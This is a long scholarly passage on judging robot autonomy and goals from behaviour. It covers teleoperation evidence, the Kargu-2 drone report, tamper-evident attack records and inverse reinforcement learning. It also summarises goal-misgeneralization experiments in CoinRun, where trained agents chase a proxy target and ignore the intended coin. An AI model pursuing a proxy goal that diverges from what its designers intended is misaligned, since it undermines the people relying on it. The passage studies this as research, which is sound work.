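None of the videos indicated when a person was steering. This is a small sample, and a missing label doesn't mean there was an operator. Unitree labels some of its posts "Fully Autonomous", including one from September 2026, but it put no such label on the launch video of its H2-X robot a few weeks later. In that video, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’*, the robot shielded a person from an attack and lifted the front of a car. Most commenters on the Chinese platform Weibo were amazed. At least one user on X was more cautious, naming autonomy among the things that would decide the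 future of such robots and asking to see what the machine could do in the real world.

A label is also only the maker's claim. Figure goes further and publishes a rule for its tests, which counts an attempt as a failure if a person has to intervene for safety. Under this rule, its newest model succeeded in 56% of attempts in thirty homes it had never seen, compared with 9% for a version that lacked one stage of training. These are the company's own figures, and the rule covers only safety interventions, so people may have been able to help in other ways. Still, the rule is more useful than the word "autonomous" because it specifies what would count against the claim.

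Where there is no label, viewers can only look for signs of an operator, and a flawless performance is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose half the robots at a series of demonstrations have hidden operators, and one in five guests who meet an operated robot notices something odd. Out of a hundred guests, fifty meet an operated robot, and forty of them notice nothing. The other fifty meet an autonomous robot and also notice nothing. So of the ninety guests who notice nothing, forty, or about 44%, met an operated robot. Noticing nothing lowers the probability of an operator only from 50% to 44%, and the drop will be even smaller as operators and their equipment get better.

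### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Turkish-backed forces allied with Libya's Government of National Accord drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reports on violations of the arms embargo, wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a loitering munition, a small drone that can circle over an area until it has a target and then explode on it.

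The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. If a Kargu-2 did attack this way, it would be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense of one that selects and engages targets without human intervention.

The panel did not write that this happened. The "or" leaves open which machines attacked which troops, and the panel described the targets as "remotely engaged", which could also mean that an operator ordered the attack from a distance. The statement about programming describes what the weapons could do, not what any of them did, and the panel cited no source for it. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, therefore treats the passage as describing a possible use, and points out that it doesn't establish for certain that such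 systems killed anyone. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the passage is a brief part of a 548-page document, and the United Nations declined to comment on it.

Better physical evidence might not have helped much. The Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually (KPBS, 2021). Wreckage could show that a Kargu-2 had been there, but the drone carries the same motors, camera and explosive in either mode. Footage from the ground would show it diving towards a truck, and footage from its own camera would show what it was aiming at, but neither would necessarily show who or what had chosen the truck.

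A recording of radio traffic would be more informative. If no signal reached the drone during its dive, nobody was steering it then, but an operator might have selected the truck beforehand and let the drone finish the attack alone. If there was a signal, the operator may only have been watching. To find out what the operator did, an investigator would need the settings from the drone's memory, if that survived the explosion, or the records of the ground station, which belong to the people under investigation. The same problem arises outside Libya. In November 2026, Anews reported that public information still doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

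### Sealing a record of each attack

Years before the Libyan case, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to produce the missing evidence. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but might allow remotely controlled ones. They noted that a permitted weapon could become a forbidden one by "throwing a (software) switch". They considered it virtually impossible to verify that no such switch existed, and expected governments to reject attempts to do so as too intrusive. So they suggested checking, after a suspicious attack, that a person had controlled the weapon, rather than inspecting its software.

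Under the proposal, the operator's console keeps a record of each attack. The record includes what the operator saw on the screen, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The government that owns the weapon stores the record because it contains military secrets.

A sealed device on the console calculates a hash of the record to prevent the government from rewriting the record later. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering even one bit of the file changes the code. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be open to everyone. The device stores the hash with the time of the command, and inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect these entries. A hash on its own looks like gibberish, so the inspectors learn nothing about the attack from it.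 If someone later disputes an attack, the government can produce its record, and the inspectors can recalculate the hash to see whether it matches the stored one.

A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires and receives the console's entry by radio. If the console's box recorded a command at 14:03:07 and the weapon's box recorded a shot at 14:03:09, the command could have caused the shot. A shot at 14:03:05 would have come too early for the command to have caused it. If a drone attacked without any connection to its operator, as the Kargu-2 supposedly could, its box would have no entry from the console.

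This would be far better evidence than wreckage, but a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it, not that the record was accurate to begin with. A government determined to cheat could feed the console a staged video. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command was the action of a particular person, and claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge. The box on a loitering munition might also not survive the explosion, leaving only the console's half of the record.

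The record also doesn't show how much the person decided. If the machine has found, ranked and tracked the targets and a soldier just says "go", the record still contains a valid human command for every attack. So Gubrud and Altmann would also require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select the target when there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. The commander would have to be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

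And the scheme covers only weapons that governments have registered, so a state could build others in secret, without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. Their shorter article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and store such weapons, and the work of national intelligence services. Their reply is more convincing for fleets of large drones than for a small drone whose software somebody changes in a workshop.

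The proposal shows how hard it can be for an observer to apply the behavioural definition of autonomy. A robot meets the definition only if it acts "without human intervention", so the observer also has to know what people are doing, and they may be in another room or another country. Gubrud and Altmann needed two sealed devices, a video of the operator's hands and an international inspectorate to establish whether someone had intervened. Defenders of the definition can reply that this is a difficulty about evidence, not about what autonomy is, and that the owner of an ordinary robot usually knows whether anyone has intervened. That is true, but the difficulty removes part of the definition's advantage over the others, because a stranger who doesn't have to examine the robot's internal workings still has to find out whether a person is intervening.

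### What people think a robot is trying to do

If the stranger establishes that nobody is driving the cleaning robot, she may then wonder what it is trying to do. People readily answer such questions from behaviour alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The stranger could calculate the forces on the robot's wheels (the physical stance), rely on how its designers meant it to work (the design stance), or treat it as an agent that wants to reach the dock and believes the gap is clear (the intentional stance).

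In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) tested which of the last two strategies people prefer. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each story had three photographs of iCub grasping, pointing, looking at something or moving its head, with two explanations below them. One explanation was mechanical, such as a fault or a calibration, and the other was mental, such as curiosity or a desire. Participants moved a slider from the middle towards the explanation they found more plausible.

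The answers leaned somewhat towards mechanical explanations, but a substantial number leaned the other way. So people don't consistently treat a humanoid robot as a mechanism or as a creature with a mind. Their view depends on the situation, and probably also on the person. *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, a 2021 study, examined whether people explain a robot differently when it behaves in a more humanlike way. It linked differences in people's sensitivity to such behaviour with how much their pupils widened, a sign of mental effort.

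The slider in the iCub study recorded which explanation people found natural, not whether they could identify the right one. The stories were fictional, and ten included digitally edited photographs, so there was no fact about why iCub had looked at the ball or reached for the box. The wording was also hard to get right. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences without the pictures, from 0 for totally mechanical to 10 for totally mental. The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and Marchesi and colleagues rewrote the unclear sentences.

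Another problem with using one slider for mental and mechanical explanations is that it treats them as opposites. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a later questionnaire of the same kind, acknowledges that it merely assumes this. The assumption is clearly wrong for the planning robot, because "it went round the chair because it wanted to get to the dock" and "it went round the chair because its search program discarded the occupied squares" can both be good explanations of the same turn.

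People may also use the language of wants and beliefs without taking it literally. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* compares this with watching a cartoon in which Donald Duck chases two chipmunks that are after his pancakes. The audience understands that he is angry without believing that he exists. Brain imaging also suggests that people treat robots differently from humans in some respects. The 2020 review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes an experiment in which brain areas associated with thinking about other minds responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program. An owner's remark that her vacuum cleaner "wants" to go home is therefore poor evidence about the vacuum cleaner and fairly weak evidence about her beliefs.

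Experimenters can better test what people learn by watching a robot if they already know the robot's priorities. In *Improving robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) showed a mobile robot called R5 to people with no special knowledge of it. Some saw only the robot, while others also saw a live display of its priorities. Those with the display understood what the robot was doing substantially better, which suggests that people who saw only its behaviour missed things simple enough to show on a screen.

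This could happen with the cleaning robot. Suppose it drives past a pile of crumbs on its way to the dock. An onlooker may think that it hasn't detected them, or that its brushes are broken. A display reading "battery low: return to dock" would correct her. She could also wrongly assume that the robot sees what she sees. If a cloth covers the dock's infrared light, the rule-based robot can't detect the dock but she can still see it, so the robot's wandering looks to her like a change of mind.

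Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham later built a smartphone version of such a display. It uses augmented reality, which adds graphics to the camera picture, to show a robot's goals and priorities while the robot works. They noted that even developers can find their own autonomous robots hard to understand.

A display can also make people feel that they understand a robot when they don't. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a questionnaire about how transparent a robot seems, with items such as "I cannot comprehend the robot's inner processes". It found that design changes don't match neatly with users' impressions. Making a robot more predictable, for instance, affects more than how predictable it seems. A test of a display should therefore ask people to predict what the robot will do next and count how often they are right.

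### Settling a particular case

A tester who has access to more than the robot's behaviour can often settle whether a person is in control. The quickest method is to cut the radio link while the robot is working. If it finishes a complicated task in a room that has changed since the cut, nobody was steering it during that time. This doesn't show whether someone was steering it before the cut, because a robot could switch to its own software whenever it loses contact and return to its operator's control afterwards. If the robot stops, it may have lost a driver or a remote planner, or it may only be following a safety rule for lost connections.

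A complete operator's log covers the period before the cut. An empty log is good evidence that nobody was operating the robot only if every command has to pass through the part of the system that keeps the record, as it would with Gubrud and Altmann's console. Tesla could have answered the questions about Burbank by publishing such a log for each robot, with separate entries for speech, arms and legs to show which parts had human help.

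Inspection is the most thorough method, especially if it covers both ends of the link. An engineer can see which outside commands the robot's software accepts, and whether a computer or a person in a headset is at the other end. Her findings apply to the software she examined, so she should keep a hash of it and, when somebody later relies on her report, check that the robot still runs the same version.

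All this establishes only whether a person is in control of the robot. A tester can learn the aims of a machine like R5 by reading the priorities its programmers wrote down, and can then check whether it acts on them. The trained cleaning robot has no such list, so she can judge its aims only from its behaviour.

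## Whether behaviour can show a rational decision-maker

Judging a robot's aims from its behaviour is hard because simple machines can look purposeful. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol and called them tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch switch, two motors and a circuit with two vacuum tubes. A tortoise drove towards a moderate light and turned away from a very bright one. When its battery ran low, bright light no longer repelled it, so it drove into its brightly lit hutch and recharged. An onlooker could easily have said that it was hungry and had gone home to eat.

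Each tortoise also carried a lamp that went out when its sensor detected light. In front of a mirror, the sensor detected the lamp's reflection, so the lamp went out. The reflection then disappeared, so the lamp came on again. The tortoise flickered and jigged about. Walter said that people might take the same behaviour in an animal as evidence of some self-awareness.

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines. One is a cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel, wired so that each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. When a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings left and speeds up towards the lamp. Braitenberg called this aggression. If the only change is to wire each sensor to the wheel on its own side, the cart swerves away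 from the lamp, which he called fear. Braitenberg thought it much easier to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way than to work out how a machine works from its behaviour.

A robot's surroundings can also make its behaviour look cleverer than it is. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but most of the irregularity comes from the beach, not from the ant. The rule-based cleaning robot would likewise take an elaborate path through a cluttered living room and a straight line across an empty one.

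### Block's machine and Dennett's reply

An observer can soon tell that these machines are not rational decision-makers by changing their surroundings. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that this test would not expose. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine looks up its replies among them. It would talk like a thoughtful person, but Block held that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

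Nobody could build such a machine, just as nobody could build Russell and Norvig's table for chess. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

On Dennett's account, a thing has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and there is nothing more to having them. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) report that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can be successfully treated this way. A description of the thermostat's goal, "it keeps the room near 20 degrees", is about as simple as a description of its response to temperature, "it starts heating below 20 degrees".

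The cleaning robots would then have goals to different degrees. The assumption that a robot wants to get to the dock predicts the planning robot's movements both when there is one chair in the room and when three chairs form a horseshoe. The same assumption predicts the rule-based robot's movements well in the first case but badly in the second.

Dennett's account is more convincing for goals than for decisions, because two robots may be equally predictable as rational agents even if only one compares courses of action. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It plays at a high level without searching ahead, but the simplest description of it is still that it wants to win.

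### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Anyone who accepts Dennett's account still has to say which goals a robot has. Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical version of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer assigns a reward to each state, and a computer looks for the controller that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, the computer starts with the controller's behaviour and looks for the reward it maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal.

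A reward of zero for every state always belongs to this set. Every course of action then has a total of zero, so whatever the robot does is as good as anything else, whether it drives to the dock, circles the table or stays where it is.

Other rewards fit too, as a small example shows. Suppose the cleaning robot moves along a row of three squares, with the dock on square 3 at the east end. It always moves east, and it stays on square 3 once it gets there. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards for arriving on each square, and let a reward count half as much for each step of delay. If the robot keeps moving east, the totals from each square are

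from square 3: r₃ + r₃/2 + r₃/4 + … = 2r₃

from square 2: r₂ + r₃

from square 1: r₁ + (r₂ + r₃)/2

Moving east is optimal everywhere if no square has a higher total than the square to its east. This is equivalent to r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≤ (r₂ + r₃)/2, and very different rewards satisfy both conditions.

| r₁, r₂, r₃ | What the robot would be after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |
| 0, 0, 1 | Being at the dock |
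| 0, 1, 1 | Being on either of the two eastern squares |
| −1, 0, 0 | Staying away from square 1 |

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general condition. Let R be the list of rewards and γ the discount for delay (one half in the example). P is a table of where the robot's usual action leads from each state, Pₐ is the same table for an alternative action a, and I is the identity matrix. The observed behaviour is optimal if, for every alternative,

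(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The left side is how much better the usual action is than the alternative in each state. If R is zero, the left side is also zero, so the condition holds for any behaviour.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh compare this to a choice of units, since an agent behaves the same whether we record its rewards in dollars or cents. The difference between liking the dock and disliking square 1 is more serious, because it could lead to different behaviour in another room.

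### A bad planner with the opposite goal

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Inferring the robot's reward is much harder if the observer doesn't know how rational the robot is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate the reward from a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. They show that for every reward, some planner turns it into exactly the behaviour observed.

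In the earlier example, the planning robot chose to go through the gap, which takes 32 seconds on average, rather than along the wall, which takes 40. At least four combinations of planner and reward explain that choice.

| Planner | Reward | Why the robot takes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest expected total | Minus the number of seconds | −32 is higher than −40 |
| Picks the lowest expected total | Plus the number of seconds | 32 is lower than 40 |
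| Ignores the reward | Zero | It would take the gap whatever the reward |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each movement the robot in fact makes, 0 for any other | Each movement is its own reward |

The robot in the second row likes delay and always does the worst thing by its own standards. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so −p combined with −R produces the same behaviour as p combined with R. The two minus signs cancel in every room, so watching the robot in more rooms doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer perfect knowledge of the behaviour from the start.

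Preferring the simplest explanation does little to distinguish a robot that likes speed from one that likes delay, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. If the program for the sensible robot, which likes speed, has 10,000 characters, adding two minus signs gives a program of 10,002 characters for the robot that likes delay. The planner that ignores its reward is also close to the simplest possible explanation. Any program for a planner and reward that explains the behaviour can produce that behaviour with a short extra instruction, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. A planner that ignores its reward and simply contains the behaviour comes close to that minimum.

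For people, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation we would find reasonable is longer still, because it has to say how strongly each bias affects each choice. Choosing the simplest explanation would then mean choosing a wrong one. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language. The planning robot is an easier case, because its map, goal and search method may be the shortest way to write down its behaviour. Several explanations would then be about equally simple, and simplicity would not favour a wrong one.

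The minus signs also look less troubling in a machine. Engineers often write route planners that search for the smallest number of seconds, and describing such a program as minimising time is equivalent to describing it as maximising minus time. But the goal an owner attributes to a robot matters when she wants to help it. If she thinks it is trying to dock, she will carry it to the dock when it gets stuck, whereas if she believed it liked delay, she would carry it away. She is sure to assume it is trying to dock, which is sensible, but she bases this on her knowledge that engineers build planners to do well at their task, not on the robot's movements.

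### Moving the dock

Even if the observer accepts that the trained robot is reasonably good at achieving its goal, she still has to choose between goals that coincided in training. In every run, the dock stood against the east wall and the robot started directly opposite it. The engineer gave the robot a point for reaching the dock. A point for reaching the east wall would have come at the same moment, so the adjustments to the network would have been identical. The training records therefore can't show which of the two goals the network ended up with, if it has either.

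If the observer starts out thinking the two goals equally likely, and both would lead the robot along the same path, she should still think them equally likely after a thousand runs in the same room. Now suppose she moves the dock to the north wall, in plain view. A robot whose goal is the east wall would go there 95% of the time, say, while one whose goal is the dock would go to the east wall only 5% of the time. If the robot drives to the east wall, this single run makes the wall 19 times as likely as the dock to be its goal, so the probability that its goal is the wall rises from 50% to 95%.

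But behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. The planning robot also drives to the old location, because its stored goal is a square on its map. An onlooker might say that it wants the dock and wrongly believes the dock is still there. She can test this by watching what it does when it arrives. A robot that wants to charge should start searching when it finds no dock, while one that wants only to be at that spot should stop. The planning robot as described has no instructions for searching, so it should stop, and on this evidence its goal is the square.

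Langosco and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They could still get past obstacles, so this differed from the ordinary failure in which an agent dies or gets stuck. Agents ignored the coin less often when it had been placed randomly in some of the training levels.

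A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that modest variety in the coin's position during training was enough for an agent to later collect it anywhere in the level. The training positions were all in the last 20% of the level.

Success rates can make an agent seem to pursue a goal it has not learned, as *CoinRun* (2023) shows. A standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent picked up coins that lay in its way and ran past the others.

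The game is a strong example because, although everyone knew what the reward had been, nobody could have learned from the original levels what the agent would do when the coin moved. The result doesn't quite show that the agent wanted to reach the end, since a habit of moving right would look the same in these levels.

### Letting the observer choose the room

CoinRun also suggests a remedy, deliberately varying the surroundings. Amin and Singh prove that this can work extremely well for an observer who can choose what every action leads to and see what the agent would do in every state.

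Suppose the cleaning robot's room has 64 squares. The observer pairs them off and lets the robot choose in each pair between staying and switching. The preferred squares go through to the next round, so six rounds identify the robot's favourite square, and another six identify the one it likes least. For each remaining square, she then lets the robot choose between staying there and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the favourite square and a 30% chance of the worst. If the robot has no preference, the square is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. By adjusting the odds seven times, halving the range each time, she can determine the value of every square to within 0.01. She tests all the squares at once, so the procedure takes 19 experiments.

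Nobody can rearrange a living room in this way, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only build walls in a maze. In one of their examples, an agent always goes to location x and sometimes passes location y on the way. The observer can learn from one maze that y is worth something to the agent, and from another that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with rewards of up to 10, the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

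These results need strong assumptions. The agent must have the same reward in every room and behave optimally in each, so it has to know about every change the observer makes. A reward of zero still fits any behaviour the observer sees, however many rooms she tries. Since the method assumes optimal behaviour, it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

Somewhat weaker assumptions can be enough. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can recover the reward of an agent whose choices are partly random, up to a constant, if she sees its behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discounts on delayed reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which an observer can recover a reward shared by several experts who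 act in different environments. For the cleaning robot, the environments might be a carpet and a polished floor.

### The probability that a robot is an agent

Inverse reinforcement learning takes for granted that there is a goal to find. Orseau and colleagues ask whether there is one at all. They compare two kinds of explanation for a path. A "device" reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last movement, while an "agent" heads for one of several possible goals and occasionally makes a mistake. If D is the probability of the path under the device explanations and A its probability under the agent explanations, and both kinds start out equally likely, then

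probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

A cleaning robot can move one square at a time in four directions. It goes east five times, meets a chair, moves north once and then goes east six times to the dock. The dock is one of four possible goals, and the other three lie behind the robot.

The agent explanation starts with a one-in-four chance that the dock is the goal. All 12 moves are on a shortest route, and if every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance of 12 correct moves is 1/13. On each of the first five moves, going north would have been just as good as going east, which halves the probability each time. Multiplying these gives A = 1/4 × 1/13 × 1/32 = 1/1,664.

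The device explanation involves three responses: going east after a move east when the square ahead is free (ten times), going north at the chair (once), and going east after a move north (once). If nothing is known about the responses beforehand, their probabilities are 1/286, 1/4 and 1/4, so D = 1/4,576. The probability that the robot is an agent is then about 73%. Going round one chair is therefore fairly weak evidence for a goal, and the result is the same for every controller that takes this path.

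Longer paths gave clearer results in the simulations that Orseau and colleagues ran.

| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device, with a chance of about 4 in a billion that it is an agent |
| Straight to a coloured balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon that is hard to reach, in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Random movement for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 92% |

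So a detour to a difficult goal can be stronger evidence than a direct route to an easy one. The method can also detect when an agent switches goals halfway, but only if its list of explanations includes agents that do this.

The probabilities depend on which explanations are on the list. The devices in these simulations couldn't sense light at a distance. If the list included a device that turns towards an infrared signal, it would explain the rule-based robot's path very well, and the probability that the robot is an agent would fall. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result subjective, because it reflects what the observer knows beforehand. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also objects that the method reveals little when the system has only a few possible behaviours, and that it uses only what the system actually did. A rock that happens to fit a pipe,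 for example, blocks the water perfectly without trying to.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and they propose testing for this. The rock does not meet the definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it intended 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

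A tester could swap the wires to the cleaning robot's wheels, so that a command to turn left makes it turn right. The rule-based robot will keep turning the wrong way. The planning robot will also go wrong until somebody corrects its record of what each command does, and will then compute different commands and reach the dock. The trained robot won't recover if its network no longer changes, but it may recover if the engineer trains it again. The driven robot will soon be back on course because its driver, who is in another building, notices the problem. In that case the agent the test finds is the driver, not the robot.

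This makes it important how a machine was created. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the fixed network it produces generally isn't. Someone who wants to know whether the robot on the carpet makes decisions may find this unsatisfying, since on this account most of the adaptation happened when the robot was designed or trained.

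The method can also distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose the robot follows the dock whenever the tester moves it. She then disconnects the dock from the mains and gives the robot time to learn that it can no longer charge there. If the robot stops following the dock, the dock mattered only as a way to charge, but if it keeps following, the dock seems to matter for its own sake.

To guarantee correct results, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents maximise expected utility after every change and always break ties between equally good options in the same way, and that nothing except a decision adapts in the relevant way. The tester must also be able to set each part of the surroundings as she likes, and the agents must be able to learn what she has done. A real robot may fail the test because it is slow to learn, so failing is weaker evidence than passing.

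### A measure of goal-directedness

Passing or failing is a crude result for a robot that heads for the dock most of the time. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use Dennett's idea to define a degree. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it has this goal helps to predict its behaviour. For a single decision with k options, the measure is

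MEG = max over β of the average of [ log p(action) − log(1/k) ]

Here p(action) is the probability that a hypothetical agent with the goal would choose the action that the real system chose. This agent favours options with higher expected utility, and β is how strongly it favours them. The term log(1/k) is the score for guessing at random. For a series of decisions, one adds the terms.

Suppose the cleaning robot stands in a corridor, and the dock is at the east or west end with equal probability. The robot goes to the dock 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the dock a probability of 0.8 and scores an average of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The robot's goal-directedness towards the dock is the difference, 0.19. If the robot always went to the dock, its goal-directedness would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

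The measure also shows why the dock has to move. If the dock is always at the east end, a robot that always goes east scores 0.69 for both the dock and the east end. If the dock is at each end half the time, the same robot scores 0 for the dock and 0.69 for the east end. A robot that follows the dock then scores 0.69 for the dock and 0 for the east end.

A robot that always drives away from the dock also scores 0.69 for the dock, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they describe how to give such robots a negative score instead. But the negative score would be a convention for describing the robot, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found.

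Doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated world with a cliff by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the intended goal fell because more ways of behaving now succeeded. When they used a computer to search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted its movements better.

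Someone still has to list what the robot's goal might be about. If the list includes the robot's own movements, any controller that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to make exactly those movements. The score may be misleadingly low if the list omits what the robot is actually trying to achieve. Recordings alone aren't enough, because the tester must also be able to run other controllers in the same surroundings. The score applies to the situations she has tried and may change in others.

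### What general competence implies

These methods all concern goals, but a rational decision-maker also needs some idea of what its actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour can reveal this in agents that accept many different goals, including goals with several steps. If such an agent is competent enough, an observer can work out from its choices how its surroundings respond to its actions.

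The tester offers the agent alternatives. Suppose the cleaning robot is on a slippery floor, where a command to move forward works with some unknown probability P. The tester might ask it to choose between bringing about "at most 80 successes in 100 attempts" and "more than 80". She then repeats the request with different numbers. If the robot is good at getting what she asks for, it should choose the more likely outcome each time, and she can estimate P from the number at which it switches.

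If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, then the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.45 for goals with two steps and 0.04 for goals with 101 steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer may be unable to infer anything about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action.

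The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, and that these have a finite number of states, follow fixed rules, and allow every state to be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden surroundings and randomness. The agent doesn't seem to need perfect reliability either. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities from an agent that failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average.

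This is a serious problem for the hope, associated with Brooks, that a robot could become generally capable without any model of the world. It is less helpful to an inspector. The theorem doesn't apply to the four cleaning robots, because none of them accepts different goals. Where it does apply, it shows that the information is present in the controller's choices, but not that the controller uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. The theorem holds for any kind of controller, so if Block's programmers wrote a lookup table that could handle enough goals, one could extract a model of the world from that too.

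The phrase "world model" may therefore suggest more than the theorem proves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that one can view even a policy that only outputs actions as implicitly containing a model. In that broad sense, a system can have a world model without ever having compared two courses of action.

### Settling the question for one robot

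An inspector who has to report on the trained cleaning robot should begin by listing the rival explanations of its behaviour, because she can only test explanations that somebody has thought of. For each pair, she can then look for a change that would make the robot behave differently depending on which explanation is right.

| Rival explanations | What to change | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
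| It heads for the dock, or for the east wall | Move the dock in plain view | Where it goes |
| It wants the dock but hasn't noticed the move, or it wants the old spot | Nothing more; let it arrive | Whether it searches or stops |
| It wants the dock itself, or it wants to charge | Disconnect the dock and put a working charger elsewhere | Which one it goes to after it has tried both |
| Its responses are fixed, or it adapts to what its actions do | Swap the wheel wires and let it practise | Whether it recovers |
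| It pursues a goal well, or pursues the opposite goal badly | No change helps | Its behaviour is the same in every room |
| It compares options, or looks up the results of an earlier comparison | No change helps within the range of the table | Its behaviour is the same throughout that range |

She should write down her predictions before each trial and use rooms that weren't part of the training. Suppose that in each room the robot would go to the dock with probability 0.95 if it wants the dock, and with probability 0.5 under a rival hypothesis. If it goes to the dock in 20 new rooms, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by more than 300,000 to 1. That would be enough for almost any practical purpose, provided she had chosen the right rival to compare. She must also assume that the robot is reasonably good at getting what it wants, which she can justify from how engineers build and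 train robots.

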